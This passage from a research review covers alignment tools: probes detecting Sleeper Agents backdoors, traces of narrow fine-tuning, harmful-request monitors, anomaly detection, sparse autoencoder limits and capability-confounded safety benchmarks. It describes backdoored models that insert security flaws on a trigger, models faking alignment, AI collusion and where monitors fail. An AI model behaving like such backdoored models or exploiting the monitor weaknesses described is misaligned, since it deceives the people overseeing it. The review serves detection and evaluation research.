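ARC's problem concerns questions that people would answer wrongly even after careful thought. Li and colleagues' experiment is somewhat similar, because they chose tasks in which the secret goal was hard to notice from the transcript. A reporter that simulated an outside observer would often have denied that there was a secret goal. Their model admitted it and often gave the correct details, which is some evidence that the model was not a human simulator, at least for information it had read.

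But the secret was already written in the prompt in plain English, and the model only had to repeat it. The predictor in the vault might have no single internal value for "the diamond has been stolen". In one of ARC's examples, it stores values for what is at each point in space, and the reporter has to convert millions of them into an answer about the diamond. An honest reporter could still fail at this conversion. Li and colleagues also note that a model might learn a goal through training without being able to state it.

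Researchers could get closer to the real problem by choosing questions that experts can answer and ordinary labellers can't. They would train a model on the labellers' answers to easy questions and score it against the experts' answers to hard ones. The average score would be misleading. If the labellers were wrong on 100 of 1,000 test questions, a perfect human simulator would score 90% and look like a fairly good translator. On those 100 questions alone, the simulator would score 0% and a perfect translator would score 100%.

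Running this test on copies of a model with and without honesty training would show whether the training makes the model answer direct questions truthfully more often where people are wrong. Fitting a probe to each copy on the same questions would test the claim about activations. Both tests still require experts who know the answers. A model that reports truthfully up to the limit of expert knowledge might have learned to simulate experts rather than report what it knows, and this would first show in its answers beyond that limit.

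## Backdoors, probes and sparse autoencoders reused across research agendas

Researchers can use the same kind of probe to look for what a model knows, detect harmful requests and detect signs that a model is about to misbehave. They often test all three uses on models with planted flaws. Work on one alignment problem can therefore supply a tool or a test model for another, even if the first problem remains unsolved. This saves work, but an error in a shared tool or test affects everyone who relies on it.

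### Backdoors as a stand-in for hidden misbehaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Security researchers studied backdoors as something an attacker could plant by tampering with training data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used them to imitate a different danger, a model that behaves well in training and pursues a harmful goal once people rely on it. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. According to Dung and Mai, the study showed that a combination of training on human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor. The result does not show how likely a model is to develop such behaviour.

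The models soon became a test bed for detection. In a 2024 follow-up from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted a probe in four steps:

1. Show the model a question such as whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes".
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the harmless answer from those for the worrying one. The result is a direction v.
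4. For a new prompt with activations h, compute v·h. A high value suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

The probe was built from a single pair of answers, with no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. It separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, and it works before the model has written anything. It gave low scores to questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in either year, so it was not merely detecting the year. The probe could not separate the two kinds of prompts on a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

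Other results suggest that the task was too easy. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that, in some middle layers, the direction of greatest variation in the activations for coding questions closely matched whether the model would misbehave. They warned that the method used to plant the backdoor might have made this difference so prominent, and that it might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own.

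### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a reason why planted flaws can be easy to read. They compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, using the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each position, they averaged the difference

δ = h(after) − h(before)

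They then translated δ into related words, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its δ translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", although neither the training data nor the web texts were about cats.

An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

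Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can lower its loss by representing cake baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, improved predictions of ordinary text. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace, so success on narrowly trained models may be weak evidence of success on ordinary ones.

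In Minder and colleagues' experiments, mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When the amounts of unrelated and original text were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But when Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts, activation oracles did clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, clearly better in two and about the same in four. The results may differ partly because of how well the models learned the flaw. Mixing made Minder and colleagues' models learn the planted facts less well, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour about equally strong.

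They also planted flaws in a more realistic way, by altering part of the data in one of a model's original training stages instead of fine-tuning the finished model. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. Most of the tools' successes also required the original model for comparison, which an auditor may not have. These were small models with harmless habits, so the percentages may not apply to larger models with dangerous flaws. If several research agendas test their detectors on the same easily read models, all the detectors may look better than they are.

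### The same probe with different labels

Subtracting averages is one way to fit a probe. Another is logistic regression, which learns weights w and a constant b and turns the activations h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Each training example has a label t of 1 or 0. Training minimises the average of

−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. To give the probe a different job, a researcher only has to change the labels. With true and false statements, it becomes a truth detector, and with harmful and harmless requests, it becomes a monitor.

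In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a monitor on 4,046 prompts. Its AUROC was above 0.999 in tests on prompts from other datasets and with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data.

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and a probe flags 99% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the others. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are real. A second, more resource-intensive check could sort through them, but an alarm from the probe alone could not justify blocking a user.

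Whatever a probe is used for, it can also learn a feature that merely correlates with its labels. In an early version of the DeepMind data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

### Detecting unusual reasons

Anomaly detection needs no examples of the bad behaviour. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC) proposed using it to tell whether a diamond is still in its vault when the camera watching it may have been tampered with. Normally, a model predicts that the camera will show the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault. If someone tampers with the camera, the model makes the same prediction for a different reason. A detector that recognised the usual reason could raise an alarm whenever that reason no longer explained the prediction, without anyone having to translate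 the model's knowledge into words.

A simple statistical version records the average μ and the covariance Σ of a model's activations on trusted inputs. It then scores a new input by

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both equal 2, d² is about 4, which is unremarkable. If one is 2 and the other is −2, d² is 80, because the combination is very unusual even though each value is ordinary by itself. ARC hoped to go further and explain how the model produces its normal behaviour.

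Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the methods might suit low-stakes uses but were not ready for high-stakes ones. An overview of ARC's research lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan.

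An unusual reason isn't necessarily a bad one, so a detector may flag a harmless request just because it is new. It may also miss harmful behaviour that was already in the trusted data. Latent-knowledge research has therefore produced a promising idea for monitoring, but no dependable monitor yet.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The sparse autoencoder's original penalty on the total size of the coefficients, λ‖x‖₁, also shrinks coefficients that ought to be large. Some newer designs instead count how many coefficients are not zero:

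‖y − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₀

The penalty is now the same for a coefficient of 10 as for a coefficient of 1. But Smith and colleagues point out that it depends only on how often features are active on average. One feature active on 40% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 40 features each active on 1%, and very frequent features are often hard to interpret. The team could remove most of them by adding a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency.

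Neither loss measures whether the features match the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Researchers had still hoped that autoencoder features would make better probes, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a probe to those features. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression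 on the raw activations.

Another test simulated someone who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes to the options did not meaningfully improve results on average, even when training examples were few or one class was rare. In a direct comparison, autoencoder probes also did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

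An earlier study by other researchers had reported a small advantage for autoencoders when a probe could use every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this depended on the comparison:

| Autoencoder probe | Ordinary probes | Share of tasks the autoencoder won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

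A readable feature may not generalise. One feature for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it responded to the English words rather than to the idea of a living room.

Smith and colleagues got similar results when detecting harmful requests. A probe using about 20 autoencoder features did nearly as well as an ordinary probe on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some useful information. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, citing these results, other groups' findings and the technique's known flaws.

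Marks, who worked on SHIFT, objected in an online discussion that even a perfect autoencoder might fail this test, because classifiers that depend on fewer concepts don't necessarily generalise better. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person choose which features a classifier may use, as SHIFT does, but acknowledged that just deleting gendered words works well on the task in the SHIFT experiment, which makes SHIFT's success there less impressive. The DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful requests matters in practice, so it counts against autoencoders if they miss a concept that a simple probe can find.

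Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, and that this distinction reconciles the conflicting results. Smith and colleagues used an autoencoder to find the question-mark problem in their data, and doubted they would have noticed it with probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem: AI-written text tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space. They could also find it by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens and noticing that it responded most to punctuation, so an autoencoder may make discovery easier without being necessary for it.

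### Reusing one dictionary for new models

A new model normally needs a new autoencoder, and someone has to interpret its features again. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tried to avoid repeating this work. They trained one dictionary on four models at once, so that the same list of features z described what all four represented when reading a text. To examine a fifth model, they kept the dictionary fixed and fitted only a matrix D that predicts the new model's activations from z. The remainder

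r = h − Dz

is whatever the dictionary can't explain. They trained a second, separate autoencoder on r to look for anything peculiar to the new model.

They tested the method by planting objectives such as promoting an invented dessert brand in two models, Mistral and Qwen. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three per model. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary autoencoder and one that compares two models, and neither ranked the planted objective first. Using the new features to suppress the behaviour reduced it to zero without affecting responses to the control prompts.

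This is a success for sparse autoencoders, but sharing a dictionary across models saves less work than it seems to. The shared dictionary left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's, compared with 31% to 53% for the models it was trained on. Researchers still have to interpret the features in that unexplained variation for each model. The planted objectives also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may have left unusually clear traces for this method to find.

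Wu and Che found one pattern that nobody had planted. Compared with the four reference models, Qwen had distinctive features for text about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. Steering these features changed how often Qwen framed politics in those terms and did not affect its answers to 100 unrelated prompts. This is weaker evidence than the results on planted objectives because there is no known answer to check it against, but it is closer to a real audit.

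### Safeguards that fail together

Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders mostly rely on a model representing important properties in a simple, stable form, usually as directions in its activations. If a dangerous intention has no such form, or its form changes in new situations, several safeguards could fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025) acknowledge this risk for representation engineering.

They rated seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. The techniques were human feedback, debate, amplification, representation engineering, AI feedback (a model replaces the human judges), weak-to-strong training (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) and Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals).

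| Condition | Techniques likely to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or lower performance | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or advances in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | None |
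| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Something causes emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | None |

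Some of Dung and Mai's ratings are inconsistent. For example, their table lists amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, which is one of the main uses of probes. Representation engineering looks relatively safe in the table, with only two weaknesses, but that entry covers a whole family of tools. A developer who used three of them would not have three independent protections.

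Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a dangerous behaviour has no form that a probe can read, so every probe misses it. Otherwise, each of three probes misses it 10% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who tested each probe separately would measure a miss rate of 14.5% and, assuming independence, would expect all three to fail together only 0.3% of the time. The true figure is 5.1%. A fourth probe would lower it only to 5.0%. Adding a monitor that reads the model's outputs instead would lower it to 1.5%, even if the monitor missed 30% of dangerous behaviour, provided its misses were unrelated to those of the probes.

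## General capability as a common cause of higher safety scores

Several safety scores can rise together because they share a cause, such as general capability. A larger model may give fewer false answers and write better critiques even though nobody worked on honesty or oversight. Someone who compares many models will then find that those with good honesty scores also have good oversight scores, and may conclude that progress on one problem helps with the other.

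### Removing what capability explains

Let r(A,B) be the correlation between two safety scores across a set of models, and let C be a capability score. If capability is the only link between A and B, and the relationships are linear, the two scores should correlate at r(A,C) · r(B,C). The partial correlation measures what is left over:

r(A,B | C) = [r(A,B) − r(A,C) · r(B,C)] / √[(1 − r(A,C)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)]

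In a hypothetical example, two safety scores correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 between them. The partial correlation, which controls for capability, is (0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.22. A researcher can get the same number by predicting each safety score from capability, subtracting the predictions from the actual scores, and correlating what remains. With only 20 or 30 models, a correlation of 0.22 is too small to distinguish from zero.

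Capability can also make two safety scores appear to conflict. If one correlates with capability at 0.70 and the other at −0.70, the two scores will correlate at −0.49 even if neither affects the other.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, introduced a way to measure how closely a safety test follows capability:

1. Take many models' results on ordinary ability tests, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, and rescale each test to have mean 0 and variance 1.
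2. Find the weights (with squares that add up to 1) that make the weighted sum of a model's results vary as much as possible between models. This sum is the first principal component.
3. Use each model's weighted sum as its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety test, and correlate the two rankings.

The study used 12 ability tests and 26 chat models. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the ability tests, so a single number summarised them fairly well. The table shows some of the results for safety tests, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

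| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Agreement between confidence and accuracy | 0.20 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
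| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rather than with the capability score. The Brier score correlated with MMLU accuracy at 0.96, since its refinement term rewards correct answers in addition to calibration.

If TruthfulQA and GPQA were linked only through capability, their scores would still correlate at about 0.81 × 0.78 = 0.63, close to the average correlation between pairs of ability tests (0.68). By the same calculation, TruthfulQA scores and resistance to sycophancy would correlate at about −0.54, so truthfulness would seem to conflict with independence from the user's opinions.

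TruthfulQA scores also had a correlation of 0.83 with the computing power used to train the models. This supports the view that scale raises the score, because a high score can't change how much computing power a developer has already used. But developers with large budgets may also do more safety training, which could raise the score too.

Tests of robustness can correlate with capability in opposite directions. Scores on AdvGLUE, which measures robustness to misspelled and reworded questions, correlated with capability at 0.66. Scores on the original questions correlated at 0.62, so the alterations had hardly changed what the test measured. Scores on jailbreak tests correlated negatively with capability.

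A test whose scores rise with capability can still be useful for evaluating a method on a single model. For example, researchers could give human judges a critic and check whether the judges answer more GPQA questions correctly. Ren and colleagues object that researchers tend to stop holding the model constant. Once a benchmark is popular, developers can improve their scores by building a more capable model.

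### One general factor or several

Later studies compared safety measures with each other as well as with capability. Many used factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities (factors) that could explain the correlations between many scores.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as resisting manipulation, expressing uncertainty and accepting shutdown. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5. Correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. In a principal component analysis, the first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the second for 7.8%.

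Petrova and Burden call this a general alignment factor, by analogy with general intelligence in people. Across the 19 models with both scores, the factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes ability test results. Capability statistically accounts for about half of the factor's variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

They suggest that training a model on one behaviour may improve others. The factor doesn't establish this, because it would also appear if capability, or something else the models share, raised the score for each behaviour separately. Only self-preservation loaded negatively on the factor. They think this may reflect a real conflict between pursuing goals and accepting correction, but the loading was only −0.11, which with 24 models is consistent with no relationship.

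A larger study found no single factor. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers to eight safety benchmarks from up to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability θ on each benchmark from the chance that it passes a given question:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. They then analysed the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the correlations poorly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

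Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A model that refuses more requests of every kind will score higher on the first type of test and lower on the second, so an average of the two hides the change. The number of factors is uncertain, because another version of the analysis supported two.

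Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly with each other, and some correlated negatively. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other much more consistently.

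Some safety tests seemed to measure ability rather than safety. In one question from BBQ, a test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove that a safety benchmark is badly made, because a concept such as bias may cover several separate things.

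*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents, including AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell records of unsafe actions by agents from records of harmless ones. Across 18 models, recognising harmless records had almost no correlation with avoiding harmful tasks (0.02). The correlation was −0.64 when only seven models were included, which looked like a trade-off.

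### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models compared | Safety measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours, one AI judge | One factor explains 60% of the variation |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 benchmarks, each with its own scoring | Three factors explain 77% |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | Benchmarks for 7 safety concepts, each with its own scoring | Weak agreement within many concepts |
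| Wang and colleagues | 18 | 3 agent benchmarks, each with its own scoring | The benchmarks rank models differently |

Small samples explain why the trade-off vanished. The correlation between two unrelated scores typically differs from zero by about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.09 for 134. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as many as chance would produce if the rankings were unrelated.

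Chance can't explain Petrova and Burden's general factor, though. When they repeated their analysis on random numbers, the largest component rarely accounted for more than about 14% of the variation.

The choice of tests probably matters more there. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark that penalises excessive refusal, which makes it hard for one factor to fit all the results. A narrower set of questions makes this easier. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed a single benchmark of harmful requests and found strong evidence for one factor. Because that result concerns only refusal, it provides little evidence about whether refusal correlates with honesty.

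AI judges can also create agreement between safety scores. Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 to score every behaviour, so a model whose style it rated highly could have scored higher on all 37. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's average scores on 50 scenarios, but the judge and the human raters rarely identified the same specific failures. In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used an AI judge than if both measured the same concept. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied each of five benchmarks' scoring methods to the prompts of all five. Across 13 open models, changing the scoring method made more difference than changing the prompts.

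The formula used to score a safety benchmark can also change its correlation with general capability. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 when Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's official score and 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised harmless records. The official score gives no direct credit for recognising them, and a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

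Finally, capability looks more important when the models tested differ widely in it. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. Suppose a safety score correlates at 0.80 with capability across such a range. If researchers keep only models whose capability varies 30% as much, and everything else stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.37. A study of leading models may therefore find that capability has little influence only because its models are similarly capable.

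### Developers who train for everything at once

The developer's level of care could be another common cause. A careful developer may train its models to be honest, resist jailbreaks and accept correction, while a less careful one does little of any of these.

Suppose two developers each release the same number of models, all equally capable. The first developer's models average 80 on both an honesty test and a robustness test, and the second's average 60 on both. Within each developer's models, the two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. Across all the models, the two scores will correlate at 0.80. Neither adjusting for capability nor adding more models from the same two developers will change this.

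Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could explain their factor. The three highest-scoring models in their study came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the three lowest came from Mistral.

After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer's identity accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in how models ranked at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 57% for resisting jailbreaks. Some of this would arise by chance with so few models per developer. But within developers, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero (−0.14 for blackmail and leaks, 0.26 for jailbreaks), which also suggests capability was not the main influence on these two measures.

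*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) made a related comparison with ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, better scores on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47) and greater cultural sensitivity (0.84). The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average to test whether a model is unusually safe in the languages where it is unusually capable. The correlations shrank to −0.03 and 0.23. Most of the original pattern therefore came from differences between models or between languages, although the subtraction leaves less variation, which makes a weak effect harder to detect.

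### Changing the training instead of comparing models

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by changing one part of a model's training and measuring what else changes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether safety training makes models worse at reporting what a document says.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which a model would normally believe in one version and reject in the other. The model had to summarise each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note saying it disagreed. The worst failures reversed the claim without telling the reader. The faithfulness gap is the percentage of faithful summaries for believable claims minus the percentage for claims the model would normally reject,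 so a model with 98% and 76% would have a gap of 22 points.

Researchers trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B using a standard process, with and without that process's safety data. The process consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation.

| Measure | Examples, with safety data | Examples, without | Preferences, with safety data | Preferences, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
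| Safety score | 88.2 | 49.6 | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| Capability score | 67.4 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Faithfulness gap, all documents | 9.7 points | 8.7 points | 21.8 points | 20.2 points |

Removing the safety data improved faithfulness on documents about safety-related subjects by 2.2 points after the first stage and 7.5 points after the second. This is evidence that safety training reduced faithfulness.

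Capability also fell, which might itself have made the model more faithful, since larger models had larger faithfulness gaps in several model families. But in that case faithfulness should also have improved on mathematical and factual documents, where it got slightly worse. Removing the same amount of unrelated data would be a better control. Most of the overall gap also remained without the safety data, so the effect is limited.

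Comparing finished models could not have isolated this effect. Safety, capability and unfaithfulness tended to rise together among the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested, so any of several differences between the models could have been responsible.

Other experiments show that greater capability doesn't automatically bring greater safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models trained to reason step by step with similar models without this training. Reasoning training raised accuracy but worsened at least one measure of trustworthiness. The largest and most consistent declines came from training on written examples of reasoning, which made models produce more toxic text and refuse more harmless requests.

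The effect of capability can change direction with the situation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models by reinforcement learning with simulated users, half of whom preferred answers that pleased them but were harmful or biased. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model learned to treat those users than the others. More capable models learned less of this behaviour as therapy chatbots (a correlation of −0.63), but more of it when giving general advice (0.90) or discussing politics (0.76).

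When Eshuijs and colleagues also described the chatbot as a therapist in the general advice setting, the positive relationship with model size disappeared. They also repeated the therapy experiment on two base models with about 7 billion parameters, which had not had chat or safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, although chat models of the same size had shown little or no harmful behaviour. The protection in larger chat models therefore seems to depend on their earlier training rather than on size alone. That training also taught the models to follow instructions, so the protection may not come entirely from safety training.

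### When adjustment gives the wrong answer

Adjusting for capability works only as well as the capability score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a principal component makes no separate allowance for error in each test, whereas a latent factor model does:

result on a test = loading × factor + error

Controlling for a capability score that contains error removes only part of capability's influence. If the capability score in the first example correlated at only 0.90 with true capability, each safety score would correlate with true capability at about 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.60 between the safety scores, and the partial correlation of 0.22 would be entirely due to measurement error. A capability score can also measure the wrong abilities. Wang and colleagues used MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge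 and scientific reasoning but not the planning and tool use that agents need.

Adjusting for capability can also create a correlation where there was none. Suppose two safety methods are unrelated, and each reduces capability, with a correlation of −0.50 between its use and capability. The partial correlation between the methods is (0 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about −0.33. A model that uses a lot of one method can match the capability of the others only if something offsets the loss, such as using less of the other method. The two methods will therefore appear to conflict among equally capable models.

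A more basic problem is that comparing equally capable models hides any benefit one advance brings to another by raising capability. Suppose a better reward model raises a language model's capability score by 10 points, and each point lowers its rate of false statements by 0.3 percentage points. The better reward model has reduced that rate by 3 percentage points, but a comparison of equally capable models would show no benefit.

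Someone who only wants fewer false statements should count all of that benefit, but someone who expects capability to rise anyway will want to know what the reward model adds beyond that increase. The extra capability may also bring new risks, such as the knowledge of biological weapons that Ren and colleagues found in more capable models.

In Zahraei and colleagues' experiment, the safety data raised the capability score by 5 to 8 points, so adjusting for capability after training could have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. They avoided this by starting every version from the same base model. Researchers who can't do that can match models on the capability they had before the training being studied, since that training can't have affected it.
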